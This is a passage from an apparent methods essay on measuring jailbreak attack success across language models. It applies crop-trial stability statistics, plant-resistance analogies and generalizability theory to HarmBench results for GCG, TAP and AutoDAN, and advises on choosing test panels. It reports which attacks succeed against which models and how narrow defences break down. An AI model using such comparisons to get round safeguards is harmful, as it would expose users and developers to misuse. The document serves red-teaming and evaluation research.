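The ecovalences of all the attacks add up to the interaction sum of squares. Shukla's stability variance (1972) converts an attack's ecovalence into an estimate of its own variance, after correcting for the other attacks' influence on the averages:

σ²(a) = [k × W²(a) − (total of all W²) ÷ (k − 1)] ÷ [(k − 2)(e − 1)]

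Within one table, σ² always rises with W², so the two indices rank attacks identically.

Lin and Binns's superiority measure (1988) compares each attack with the best attack on each target:

P(a) = sum over targets of [y(a, t) − highest ASR on t]² ÷ 2e

A low P is good, although a summary table in the review by Pour-Aboughadareh and colleagues recommends the highest value.

Other indices use only ranks. Mohammadi and Amri (2012), in *Analysis of genotype×environment interaction in rain-fed durum wheat of Iran*, applied several of them to 14 wheats in 16 environments. One is the variance of an entry's ranks:

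rank variance = sum over targets of [rank of a on t − average rank of a]² ÷ (e − 1)

For the 3-by-3 HarmBench table, the five indices give these values:

| | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest ASR, % | 5.5 to 65.5 | 9.3 to 60.8 | 0.5 to 66.0 |
| Variance across targets | 903 | 748 | 1,161 |
| Ecovalence | 856 | 1,098 | 205 |
| Shukla's stability variance | 744 | 1,107 | −233 |
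| Superiority measure | 510 | 127 | 490 |
| Variance of ranks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By variance across targets, TAP is the most stable attack and AutoDAN the least. Ecovalence reverses this order. AutoDAN's success rates vary widely, from low on Llama and R2D2 to high on Vicuna, but they closely follow the average rate for each target. Shukla's formula gives AutoDAN a negative variance estimate, which can happen when the true variance is small.

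The reversal follows from how the two indices are related. An attack's distance from its own average on a target is β(t) + γ(a, t). Squaring this and adding over targets gives

(e − 1) × S²(a) = sum of β(t)² + W²(a) + 2 × sum of β(t)γ(a, t)

The first term is 1,155 for every attack. The last term is +962 for AutoDAN, which gains most on the weakest target. It is −757 for TAP, which does worse than expected on Vicuna and better than expected on R2D2. TAP's interaction is the largest of the three, but it makes TAP's results more even because it partly cancels the differences between targets.

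The superiority measure favours TAP for another reason. GCG trails by 55.3 points on R2D2, and the square of that deficit accounts for nearly all of GCG's score, while TAP never trails by that much.

The rank variances are equal because each attack comes first, second and third once. If GCG had succeeded on three more of the 400 requests to Vicuna, it would have ranked ahead of AutoDAN there, and the rank variances would have been 1.33 for GCG and 0.33 for AutoDAN. Ranks don't reflect the size of a lead, so a trivial change in a close result can change the rank variance a lot.

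An attack's ecovalence also depends on which other attacks are in the table. With all 16 of HarmBench's text methods included, AutoDAN's ecovalence on the same three targets rises from 205 to 545, although its own results are the same and their variance across targets stays at 1,161. A hypothetical fourth attack that succeeded on exactly 60 percent of requests to every target would have an ecovalence of about 650 in the small table, compared with 517 for AutoDAN. Ecovalence would therefore rate this constant attack as less stable than AutoDAN, whose success rate ranges from 0.5 to 66 percent.

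FAO prefers static measures partly because they don't depend on the other entries. Static measures are also somewhat more repeatable from one set of trials to the next, although both kinds of measure are clearly less repeatable than average yield. FAO recommends about eight or more trials for a reasonably reliable estimate. Three targets are enough to show how the indices disagree, but not to establish that an attack is stable.

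### Performance and stability from a factor model

Smith and Cullis (2018), in *Plant breeding selection tools built on factor analytic mixed models*, start from the factor-analytic model instead of the raw table. If all the targets' loadings on the first factor, δ₁(t), are positive, they treat an attack's score on it, x₁(a), as its general strength and use the later factors to measure crossover. The two summaries are then

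overall performance = x₁(a) × average of δ₁(t)

instability = √{sum over targets of [x₂(a)δ₂(t) + x₃(a)δ₃(t) + …]² ÷ e}

In the 3-by-3 table, R2D2 has the opposite sign to the other two targets on the first GGE axis, so the first summary doesn't work. With all 16 methods the signs agree, and the GGE axes can stand in roughly for the factors of a mixed model:

| Points | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
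| Plain average, relative to all 16 methods | +11.2 | +17.0 | +4.5 |
| Overall performance | +2.6 | +19.2 | +5.6 |
| Instability | 20.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

GCG has a higher average than AutoDAN but a lower overall performance, because the first axis gives R2D2 far more weight than Llama. TAP has the highest ecovalence of the three but is the most stable in this analysis, which counts its good result on R2D2 as general strength. Ecovalence counts that result as a departure from the average.

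Smith, Norman and colleagues (2021), who include two of the tool's developers, warn in *Plant Variety Selection Using Interaction Classes* that overall performance can mislead unless the first factor explains a large share of the variation. In their Australian wheat data, it explained 47.5 percent, and one variety ranked first in one group of environments but only in the middle in another. They therefore calculate a separate overall score for each group. The first axis explains 58 percent of the variation for the 16 HarmBench methods, so the same problem could arise there.

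### The same table with models as entries

A buyer choosing between models needs a low ASR, and a stable ASR can still be high. The variance in ASR across the three attacks is 273 for Llama, 73 for Vicuna and 851 for R2D2. Vicuna is the most stable because every attack works well against it.

The FAO manual describes Kataoka's 1963 index, which combines the average with the static variance. For a variety with average yield m and standard deviation S, the index is m − Z × S, where Z depends on how often the farmer wants the yield to exceed the index. If yields follow a normal distribution, Z is 0.675 for 75 percent of cases and 1.645 for 95 percent. The manual suggests about 70 percent for modern farming in favourable regions and 95 percent for subsistence farming in poor ones.

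A high ASR is bad for the buyer, so the sign changes, and m + Z × S is the rate that the chosen share of attacks should stay below:

| ASR, % | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three attacks | 14.1 | 60.8 | 27.8 |
| Index for 75% of attacks | 25.3 | 66.6 | 47.5 |
| Index for 95% of attacks | 41.3 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Highest of three attacks | 32.5 | 66.0 | 60.8 |

Llama is the safest model in every row. R2D2 looks much safer than Vicuna on average but barely safer in the worst case, and a buyer who wanted protection against 95 percent of attacks would rank it slightly behind Vicuna. That ranking depends on fitting a normal curve to three attacks, and the estimated attack success rates for both models are higher than any that Mazeika and colleagues measured on them over all 400 text requests.

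The 5.2-point difference between R2D2's and Vicuna's worst cases is about 1.5 standard errors. But the copyright requests almost never succeed, which lowers both rates. On the 200 stand-alone requests, the highest rates are 90.0 percent for Vicuna and 76.5 percent for R2D2, so R2D2 does have an advantage in the worst case. That advantage is still much smaller than the difference between their averages on those requests, which are 82.3 percent for Vicuna and 29.0 percent for R2D2.

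For most of HarmBench's models, the choice between average and worst case matters less. Across the 19 open models that faced all 16 text methods, the two rankings correlate at 0.88, as one would expect if robustness were mostly general. R2D2 ranks fourth by average and sixth by worst case. Its highest ASR, 60.8 percent, is about the same as Koala 7B's 60.5 percent, although its average is only 18.9 percent and Koala's is 46.9 percent.

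### The case for the maximum

An attacker who can choose a method can switch to TAP if GCG fails on R2D2, so the average attack success rate across methods gives a narrow defence too much credit. R2D2 training lowered the average over GCG, TAP and AutoDAN from 70.3 percent on ordinary Zephyr 7B to 27.8 percent, a fall of 42.6 points. For an attacker who always used the best of the three methods against each model, the rate fell only from 75.0 to 60.8 percent, about a third as much.

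Testers can also lower an average by adding weak attacks. Going from three methods to all 16 reduces Vicuna's average from 60.8 to 42.8 percent and R2D2's from 27.8 to 18.9 percent, while each model's highest rate stays the same.

The maximum should cover only attacks that the attacker can run. If Vicuna and R2D2 were available only through a closed interface, GCG and AutoDAN couldn't run. Among the eight methods that HarmBench could still use, the highest ASR is 60.8 percent for both models, so R2D2's worst-case advantage disappears. Vicuna's figure comes from a transfer attack built partly on Vicuna itself, but a transferred version of TAP also reaches 59.8 percent against Vicuna.

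Even the correct maximum can understate the risk from a patient attacker, who may use a different attack for each request. Union coverage measures that risk.

### The case for the average

The average suits an operator who knows what mix of attacks to expect. If w(a) is the share of attempts that use attack a, the expected ASR is

exposure of target t = sum over attacks of w(a) × y(a, t)

An equal-weight average assumes that every attack is equally common, and other weights can change the order of the models. R2D2 is safer than Vicuna under any mix of the three attacks in which TAP makes up less than five sixths, and safer than Llama if at least two thirds of the attempts use GCG. A company whose logs show mostly copied public jailbreaks might reasonably use weights like these. If it used the maximum instead, it would be planning for an attack that few of its users attempt.

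An average is also less sensitive to errors than a maximum. If a faulty judge adds 20 points to one cell out of 16, the average rises by 1.25 points, but the maximum can rise by the full 20.

### Why a maximum over noisy cells is too high

Random error also biases a maximum upwards, even if every cell is correct on average. The highest measured rate tends to come from an attack that was lucky as well as strong. If k attacks have the same true ASR and independent errors, then approximately

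expected highest ASR = true ASR + c(k) × standard error

where c(k) is the average largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for ten attacks and 2.04 for thirty. If every attack truly succeeds on 20 percent of requests, the expected maximum is:

| Expected highest ASR, % | 10 attacks | 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 requests per cell | 29 | 32 |
| 400 requests per cell | 23 | 24 |

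A model that has faced thirty attacks will therefore look worse than an equally robust model that has faced ten. The bias is smaller when all the attacks use the same requests, because the results then share some of their random error.

The bias also varies between models tested in the same way. It almost vanishes when one attack has a much higher success rate than the others, as TAP does among the three attacks on R2D2. On Vicuna, GCG and AutoDAN have nearly the same success rate, which would raise the expected maximum by about 1.3 points if their true rates were equal. This difference in bias makes R2D2 look slightly better relative to Vicuna.

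Testers can avoid the bias by choosing the strongest attack on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another. Of the three attacks, GCG does best against Vicuna on the stand-alone requests. On the 100 requests with a background passage, GCG succeeds 80 percent of the time, and AutoDAN does best at 84 percent. TAP is the strongest attack on R2D2 in both sets and succeeds 78 percent of the time on the second. Choosing the attack in advance therefore reduces the gap between the two models from six points to two. If this method errs, it gives too low a rate, because the attack chosen on the first set may not be the strongest on the second.

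A maximum can also be too low because nobody tested the best attack. More requests reduce the bias from noise but not the bias from untested attacks.

### Weather doesn't choose its target

One weakness of the comparison with crops is that attackers adapt. FAO's *Objective and analysed information* recommends that breeders exploit differences between places, which recur, and treat differences between years as instability, because nobody knows next year's weather at sowing time. The weather doesn't depend on which variety the farmer sows, but next year's attacks depend on which models developers release and how they defend them.

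Every index above is calculated from past attacks. A variance or average predicts future results only if future attacks resemble past ones, and a successful defence gives attackers a reason to change. The maximum is less affected because it allows for attackers switching between known methods, but it doesn't cover new ones.

Crops do have opponents that adapt, the fungi, worms and other organisms that cause disease. In the 1960s, the plant pathologist J. E. Vanderplank distinguished two kinds of resistance to them by whether the plant variety and the strain of the pathogen interact. Horizontal resistance works about equally well against every strain, so the ranking of varieties stays the same from strain to strain. Vertical resistance works against some strains and fails against others. If strains are the attacks and varieties the targets, horizontal resistance belongs to β(t) and vertical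 resistance to γ(a, t). The first two views of jailbreaks differ over which kind of robustness models mostly have.

*Quantitative resistance differences between and within natural populations of Solanum chilense*, a study of wild tomatoes, gives the usual genetic explanation. Horizontal resistance comes from many genes with small effects and slows a disease without stopping it, while vertical resistance depends on a single major gene and can be complete.

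### How vertical resistance breaks down

*Beyond Resistance Genes* explains why major genes are so specific. A pathogen releases proteins that help it infect the plant. The major gene produces a receptor that recognizes one of these proteins, and the plant kills its own cells around the infection to starve the pathogen. A strain that escapes recognition can infect the plant, and if farmers grow the resistant variety widely, that strain has an advantage over the others.

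The advantage can take effect quickly. According to *Current Status of the Disease-Resistant Gene(s)/QTLs, and Strategies for Improvement*, a review of diseases in Indian mustard, vertical resistance may stop working after three to five crop seasons. *Virulence of Hungarian Plasmopara halstedii Isolates on Sunflower Differential Lines* reports that Pl6, a once widely used sunflower gene, did not effectively protect against any of the downy mildew samples tested. The study suggests that long reliance on Pl6 favoured the strains that could overcome it.

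Pathogens don't always need a new mutation to overcome resistance. *The potato cyst nematode Globodera pallida overcomes major potato resistance* attributes one breakdown to selection among variants already present in the worm populations. Populations that did well on one resistant potato variety also tended to do well on others, apparently because the varieties shared a resistance gene. A strong correlation between targets can therefore come from the failure of a single shared defence, and doesn't by itself show that the targets differ in general robustness. The same caution applies to jailbreaks that transfer between models with similar safety training.

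### Problems with the distinction

Vanderplank's distinction combines how many genes are involved, whether the resistance is complete, and whether it depends on the strain, but these can vary separately. For example, a single gene could give partial protection against every strain. Visible symptoms don't always separate the two kinds of resistance either. The cell death that major genes trigger can range from a few cells to large lesions, and *Comparative transcript profiling by SuperSAGE identifies novel candidate genes*, a study of potato blight, notes that the line between this response and quantitative resistance is not always clear.

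Whether a trial finds an interaction also depends on which strains the researcher tests. Before any strain could defeat Pl6, a trial would have found the gene effective against all of them, and its resistance would have looked horizontal. Now that every sampled strain defeats it, a trial would again find no interaction. Only a trial during the breakdown, when some strains could defeat the gene and others couldn't, would have revealed that the resistance was vertical. A researcher can therefore show that resistance is vertical by finding one strain that defeats it, but can only call it horizontal against the strains tested so far.

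This is a reason not to read too much into similar results across attacks. A model that resists ten related attacks equally well may have a general defence, or it may have a narrow one that all ten trigger. R2D2 would look robust to anyone who tested only GCG, its two variants and AutoPrompt, since none of them has a success rate above 5.5 percent against it.

R2D2 also had both kinds of effect. Its training lowered the ASR under every text method, by more than 43 points on average but by only 5.7 points under TAP. If we take the smallest fall as the protection that holds against every method, most of R2D2's improvement is specific to certain attacks.

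### Where the comparison with plant disease fails

A strain is the same organism whichever variety it infects, but many attacks are procedures that write new prompts for each target. A fixed jailbreak template resembles a strain. TAP, which rewrites its prompts after every refusal, is more like a population of strains evolving within a single test. Narrow defences should fail sooner against such attacks, and R2D2's results are consistent with that.

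Pathogens change through mutation and selection over seasons, and a new strain has to spread from field to field. Attackers can work out why an attempt failed, deliberately combine two methods, and publish the result to everyone the same day. So the three to five seasons that a mustard gene may last are no guide to how long a safety measure will last.

Defenders have an advantage too. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can change the model's filters or retrain it as soon as a new attack appears, whereas a farmer can't replace a variety mid-season. Developers lose this advantage when the weights are downloadable, because they can't recall the copies that people already have.

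Finally, a farmer who loses a tenth of the crop to disease can still sell the rest, so average loss is a sensible measure. But an attacker who wants one dangerous set of instructions needs only one success, and the model's refusals to everyone else don't undo the harm. For requests of that kind, the worst case matters more than it does in farming. For minor harms that accumulate over many users, such as spam, the average is still the better guide.

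## When one target is enough and how to choose a panel

An average or a worst case describes only the targets in the table. A red-teamer who finds that one attack beats another on a single model usually hopes the order will hold on untested models. The three views of rank reversals give different advice about how many targets are needed to check this. If robustness is general, one or two should be enough. If vulnerability depends on the particular pairing of attack and model, the red-teamer needs a panel, meaning a set of targets that represents a wider population. If most reversals come from measurement, a better judge and equal attempt budgets would help more than extra targets. Once the testing conditions are fixed, the number of targets needed depends on the size of the interaction relative to the gap between the attacks.

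### How often a few targets give the wrong order

Suppose attack A beats attack B by Δ points on average over every target the red-teamer cares about. On one target t, A's lead is

Δ + γ(A, t) − γ(B, t)

Let σ be the standard deviation of an attack's interaction across targets. If the two attacks' interactions are independent, their difference has a variance of 2σ², and the average difference over m randomly drawn targets has a variance of 2σ²/m. The red-teamer gets the order wrong when that average difference falls below −Δ. With normally distributed interactions and no sampling error, the probability is

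P(wrong order) = Φ(−Δ√m ÷ (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. If the true gap is 10 points and σ is 15, the chance of a wrong order is about 32 percent with one target, 15 percent with five and 7 percent with ten. Bringing it below 5 percent takes 13 targets.

HarmBench suggests what σ might be in practice. After subtracting sampling error, the interaction of GCG, AutoDAN and TAP has a standard deviation of about 11 points over the 19 open models, and about 5.5 points without R2D2 and the three Llama 2 models. For a true gap of 10 points, the chance of a wrong order is:

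| Targets tested | σ = 5.5 | σ = 11 | σ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 32% |
| 5 | under 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10 | under 1% | 2% | 7% |

The best and worst of those three attacks differ by only about 3 points in their averages over the 19 models. If the true gap is that small and σ is 11, a red-teamer would need 73 targets to have a 95 percent chance of ordering them correctly, and there is little reason to want an answer that precise.

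Attacks that work in similar ways are easier to rank because their interactions rise and fall together across targets. If the interactions of attacks A and B have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference drops from 2σ² to 0.4σ², so one target compares them as precisely as five would if the interactions were uncorrelated.

Sending more requests to each target doesn't fix the problem, because it reduces only the sampling error. With 50 requests per attack, rates near 50 percent and σ at 15, testing on one target gives the wrong order about 33 percent of the time. Raising the number of requests to 400 lowers this to 32 percent, while spreading those 400 over eight targets lowers it to 11 percent.

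### When one target suffices

A single target gives the right order at least 95 percent of the time if the true gap is more than about 2.3σ. That is 26 points if σ is 11, and 13 points if σ is 5.5.

One target gives no estimate of σ, and the gap measured there already contains the interaction. Plant breeders have the same problem with single trials. Yan (2021), in *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding*, explains that the usual measure of reliability is too high for a trial in one place and one year, because the results include an interaction that can't be estimated. Yan advises using that figure to judge data quality, not to choose varieties. A red-teamer with one target therefore has to borrow σ from other studies, and should say so.

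One target is also enough when the claim concerns only that target. A developer deciding which attack to defend against before releasing a model needs results on that model, and an attack's average results on other companies' models are at most suggestive. A single well-checked success on one target is also enough to prove that a model can fail.

Even then, the claim should cover only the configuration that was tested. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, ran Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts and found that its ASR ranged from 22 to 80 percent. Describing Gemma 3 4B in general therefore requires a panel of configurations, even though they all share one set of weights.

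### Generalizability theory

Testers with more than two attacks need a measure for the whole ranking, and generalizability theory provides one. The theory comes from educational testing, where a teacher grading essays wants to know whether the pupils would rank the same with other graders and other questions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, describes two steps. A generalizability study estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be.

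For attacks tested on m targets with the same n requests on each, the coefficient is

G = σ²(a) ÷ [σ²(a) + σ²(at)/m + σ²(ar)/n + σ²(e)/(mn)]

Here σ²(a) is the variance of the attacks' true averages, σ²(at) is the attack-by-target interaction, σ²(ar) is the attack-by-request interaction (some attacks suit some requests better than others), and σ²(e) is the remaining variance, including luck. G is 1 if new targets and requests would give the same results, and 0 if the differences between attacks' averages are all due to interaction and error. If each target gets its own requests, the tester divides σ²(ar) by mn instead of n.

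Only m reduces the attack-by-target term. As n grows without limit on a single target, G approaches σ²(a) ÷ [σ²(a) + σ²(at)] and stops there. Suppose the attacks' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points and σ is 15, so that the two variances are 100 and 225. Let each target have its own requests, with a combined variance of 2,000 for σ²(ar) and σ²(e). Each of these designs uses 400 responses per attack:

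| Targets | Requests per target | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.86 |

With one target, even unlimited requests would reach only 0.31.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this kind of ceiling for judges. The study collected 350,000 judgments of language models' answers from nine judge models and separated the variation due to models, questions, judges and their interactions. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the coefficient could not exceed 0.60 with one judge, however many questions it graded. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30. Both ceilings apply to an attack test with one judge and one target, because the tester can't average out either interaction.

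The ceiling depends on which judges are eligible. When Anand dropped an old judge model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate, leaving six current models, the ceiling on MT-Bench rose from 0.60 to 0.80. It reached 0.99 when the judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each answer alone, although answers shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. So a tester should try to reduce an interaction before averaging over it.

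Kishore shows that repetition can be misleading, using simulated ratings of 120 letters by three language models. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at about 0.93, but treating prompts and models as sources of error lowered the coefficient to 0.74. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, whereas four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

G applies to rankings. For an actual rate, such as "this attack succeeds on 40 percent of requests to current models", the targets' main effects also count as error, because a panel of weak targets raises every attack's ASR. These effects are large in HarmBench's 19-model table. An attack's average ASR has a standard error of about 21 points with one randomly chosen target, 9 points with five and just under 5 with twenty. A panel that ranks attacks well can therefore still estimate their success rates poorly.

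Kishore also distinguishes random conditions, which represent a population, from fixed ones, which are the only ones of interest. In the simulation, treating the three models as fixed raised the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98 because their disagreements became part of what the ratings measured. A company that uses exactly three models can also treat its targets as fixed, since it doesn't need to generalize to others. It can then use the interaction to see which attack to worry about on each model.

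### Setting the numbers from a pilot study

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors that vary in real use, to show where the variance lies before testers spend the full budget. For red-teaming, this means running every attack in the pilot on several targets, with enough requests to separate interaction from sampling error.

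The estimates then set n and m in turn. If preparing an attack for a new target costs c times as much as one response, and each target gets its own requests, the cheapest design has

n = √(c × σ²(e) ÷ σ²(at))

With c at 100 and the variances used above, n is about 30. Rearranging the formula for G shows that a G of 0.75 requires the number of targets, m, to be at least 3 × [σ²(at) + σ²(e)/n] ÷ σ²(a), which is nine here.

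Yan uses a coefficient of 0.75 as the standard for crop trials. To meet it, the number of locations must be at least three times the ratio of interaction variance to variety variance. Yan also suggests a rough rule for using the results: the share of entries dropped should not exceed the coefficient. A red-teamer who tested 30 attacks and got a G of 0.75 would therefore drop at most 22 and keep at least eight.

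A pilot can easily mislead. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* reports that the number of locations needed in Canadian trials ranged from about 2 to 29, because the ratio of interaction variance to variety variance differed so much between years and regions. In attack tests, a few unusual targets can also account for most of the interaction. A tester who drew five of HarmBench's 19 open models at random would have a 26 percent chance of missing R2D2 and all three Llama 2 models. The pilot would then suggest a σ near 5.5, when the value for all 19 models is 11.

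### Coefficients for model safety

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied the theory to model safety. It tested six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions and refusal of harmless requests. Each model ran in four deployment setups. In one it answered directly, and in the other three it worked inside a scaffold, a program that adds reasoning steps, has several copies of the model check each other, or splits the task among them. The study scored 60,112 responses.

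With models as the entries and both benchmarks and setups as random conditions, the coefficient was 0.251 (95 percent interval 0 to 0.879). The model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59 percent of the random variance. Gringras projected that using twelve benchmarks and eight setups would raise the coefficient to only 0.51, and concluded that the decision to deploy a model shouldn't be based on a single safety score.

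The interval is too wide to show that such a score is unreliable. The main calculation used only five models, because Gemini 3 Pro had no results for the flattery benchmark. Other reasonable choices gave coefficients of 0, 0.37 and 0.58. The study does clearly show that averages can hide opposite effects. Splitting the task among copies barely changed the average flattery score, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

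Gringras crossed models with benchmarks rather than attacks. The benchmarks measure different qualities, so a model can rank first on one and last on another without inconsistency. Attacks that pursue the same harmful requests should agree more. When GCG, TAP and AutoDAN are used to compare HarmBench's 19 open models, G is 0.88, and a single attack would give about 0.71. When the models are used to compare the attacks, the estimate of G is zero, because the attacks' averages differ by less than the interaction alone would produce.

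A buyer could rank those models fairly well with three attacks (a coefficient of 0.88), but a red-teamer couldn't rank the three attacks with 19 models (a coefficient of zero). Because both figures come from the same table, people can cite it to argue either that robustness is general or that vulnerability depends on the pairing of model and attack. The 0.88 is high largely because HarmBench includes a wide range of models. When Anand compared only ten current frontier models, differences between models accounted for just 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variance on three of four question sets, so a buyer choosing among close competitors should expect a lower coefficient.

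### Defining the population and grouping the targets

Crop scientists first define the population of environments a variety is meant for, including the soils, weather, pests and farming practices growers are likely to meet. A red-teamer might similarly define a population of models, such as "chat models that the public can reach through a company's interface this year, with their normal filters". Under that definition, an open model without filters doesn't belong in the panel, even if it is convenient to test.

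Breeders then look for mega-environments, groups of environments with the same best varieties. In Yan's example of oat trials in Quebec between 2013 and 2019, the test sites fell into two groups. Geography predicted most of the grouping, but varieties at La Pocatière, in the northern zone, ranked much as they did in the south.

Yan criticizes an analysis of maize trials in six African countries. The analysis treated each country as a possible mega-environment, found no support for this, and concluded that the region had no divisions. National borders don't follow climate, so it could have missed real groups. Grouping models by developer or ancestry carries the same risk, as the contrast between Llama 2 and Vicuna shows. It is better to group targets by the correlation between their ASRs across attacks.

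The groups also have to stay the same over time. *LG biplot* (Yan, 2019) found the same northern and southern groups of sites in oat trials from 2006 to 2010 and from 2014 to 2018, even though breeders had replaced most of the varieties. The method compares correlations between sites within each year, so it doesn't need the same varieties every year. This would suit red-teaming, where each year's studies use new attacks.

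The drawback of splitting a panel is that each group has fewer targets. The two Quebec groups had a correlation of 0.65, and testing them separately would have taken about 12 sites in an average year, compared with 8.4 for the undivided region. Separate panels are worthwhile only if the best attack differs enough between groups to change what a tester would do.

### Choosing the targets

A good site for testing crop varieties discriminates between them and represents its region. *Enhancing Genetic Gains in Grain Yield and Efficiency of Testing Sites* advises breeders to select varieties at sites that do both, and to avoid sites where varieties hardly differ. Similarly, a target discriminates well between attacks if their ASRs on it are widely spread, and it is representative if those ASRs closely follow the attacks' averages over the group of targets.

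Very weak and very robust targets make it hard to tell which attacks are stronger. Almost any attack works on the weakest models. At the other extreme, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the previous versions, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so these four models don't separate the 1,500 attacks by that measure. They still belong in a panel if the claim covers them, but the tester would need stronger attacks or a finer measure, such as the share of requests on which each attack succeeds.

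R2D2 discriminates well between attacks but represents few other models, so it is more useful for exposing attacks with a narrow mechanism than for choosing the best attack overall. Vicuna 7B and 13B react so similarly to attacks that a tester gains little by including both.

A typical target isn't always the best choice. Mohammadi and Amri compared warm, cold and moderate sites for wheat in Iran and found that the warm and cold sites were both more discriminating and more representative than the moderate one. Beyene and colleagues found that one Ethiopian site, Holeta, ranked first on both measures for maize. That result comes from one season, and a site that looks ideal one year may not the next.

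### Testing only part of the table

Running every attack on every target soon becomes expensive. Plant breeders save money by sparse testing, in which they grow each variety at only some of the sites and use a statistical model to predict its results at the others. *Genomic Prediction Enhanced Sparse Testing for Multi-environment Trials* gives the example of 843 maize lines and three sites, for which a full trial would take 2,529 plots. With money for only 843 plots, a breeder can grow a third of the lines at all three sites, grow each line at one site, or mix the two.

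*Sparse testing designs for optimizing predictive ability in sugarcane populations* reports that very few varieties had to overlap between sites and that sparse testing could cut field work by up to 83 percent. In *Sparse testing designs for optimizing resource allocation in multi‐environment cassava breeding trials*, Lubanga, Ifie and colleagues (2025) tried a similar range of designs on 435 cassava varieties at five sites in Nigeria and found that predictions improved with more training data.

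Attack tests need more overlap than these figures suggest. The crop predictions can use genetic markers, which show how closely two varieties are related even if they never grew at the same site, but attacks have nothing as informative. If one set of attacks runs only on some targets and another set only on the rest, nobody can tell strong attacks from weak targets.

A workable design for 30 attacks and ten targets would run five varied attacks on all ten targets and each of the other 25 on four targets, with every target getting ten of those 25. This requires testing 150 attack-target pairs instead of 300. Results from the five common attacks show how the targets are related, and the estimates for the other 25 use that information.

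Researchers have begun to fill in tables of benchmark scores this way. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does it for 84 models and 133 benchmarks. One of the methods it compares fills the empty cells with initial guesses, fits a few axes to the whole table as AMMI does, restores the known scores and repeats. *CollabEval* (2026) relies on a set of anchor models with known results, and suggests refreshing the set periodically so that old data stay relevant. Evaluators have to plan for overlap, though. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) notes that models on curated leaderboards answer nearly all the same questions, while models in deployed systems share almost none.

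These methods predict a cell best when it follows the general pattern. Red-teamers often care most about exceptions, such as the one attack that breaks an otherwise safe model, and a smooth prediction will miss them. Predicted cells can help decide what to run next, but they are not evidence that an untested attack fails.

### Model releases as years

Breeders repeat trials over several years because only the interactions tied to a place are likely to recur. If a model family corresponds to a place and a generation of releases to a year, the coefficient for f families and g generations becomes

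G = σ²(a) ÷ [σ²(a) + σ²(af)/f + σ²(ag)/g + σ²(afg)/(fg) + σ²(e)/(fgn)]

Adding families does not reduce σ²(ag)/g. If every developer patches the same popular jailbreak within a few months, that jailbreak will do badly on all of this year's models, and testing twenty families instead of five won't show how it does on other generations. For the Quebec oats, Yan estimated that reaching a coefficient of 0.75 took 3.2 years of trials on average, with estimates from 1.2 to 6.3 years depending on the period.

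Two releases are too few to show a trend. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by language models, compared functionality with security across successive model versions. For three developers, comparing only the first and newest versions would show that the gap between functionality and security had narrowed, but not that it had widened in between.

Releases also differ from years because they tend to change in one direction. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that newer models in a family were generally less vulnerable. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 may be an exception. Where there is a trend, old releases are not random draws from the same population as future ones, so a tester should give recent results more weight. Yan makes the same point about crop trials in a changing climate.

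### Predicting a new model from a few prompts

A panel can also save work when a new model appears. Helm and colleagues sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, converted each response into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and measured how far apart the models' average responses were. The resulting map, which they call a behavioral geometry, places models that answer alike close together. They could then estimate a new model's ASR from its neighbours.

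The predictions were tested on 79 models with 2,622 attack prompts. The task was to find the most vulnerable quarter of the models, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0.25 for guessing here. The score was 0.94 with 50 prompts per new model and 0.84 with ten.

The 0.94 comes mostly from the 50 prompts rather than the map. The prediction combines the map with the new model's own ASR on those prompts, and with 50 prompts that ASR had 84 percent of the weight. The map alone scored 0.87. It helps more when there are few prompts. With five, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the new model's own ASR.

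Helm and colleagues also tested whether defences transfer between models. Each defence was one example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's message. They chose the best of 220 examples for each of 23 development models, then gave every other model the defence of its nearest neighbour on the map. Using only three well-spread development models gave 93 or 99 percent of the reduction in ASR obtained with all 23, depending on the judge. Taking the defence from the nearest model on the map reduced ASR by 33 points under the keyword judge, compared with 29 points when it came from a model by the same provider. Under a language-model judge, the reductions were 22 and 21 points.

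This is encouraging for small panels, but it doesn't show that three targets are enough to rank attacks. The figures for three models come from only 15 targets and one kind of defence, which also cut the share of harmless requests that the development models answered from 73 to 41 percent. The attack prompts all came from one benchmark, so the study measured overall susceptibility, not whether different attack methods rank the models differently. The way of choosing the panel still carries over. It involves placing the models on a map and taking the one nearest the centre of each cluster. For ranking attacks, the map would be based on the models' ASRs under several attacks.

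### Available models are not a random sample

The misranking formula and G both assume a random sample of targets. In practice, testers use the models they can access and afford. Open models are overrepresented because testers can run every kind of attack on them, and several often come from the same family.

Related targets count for less than their number. If m targets come in families of k, and the interactions within a family have a correlation of r, they are worth only

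m ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

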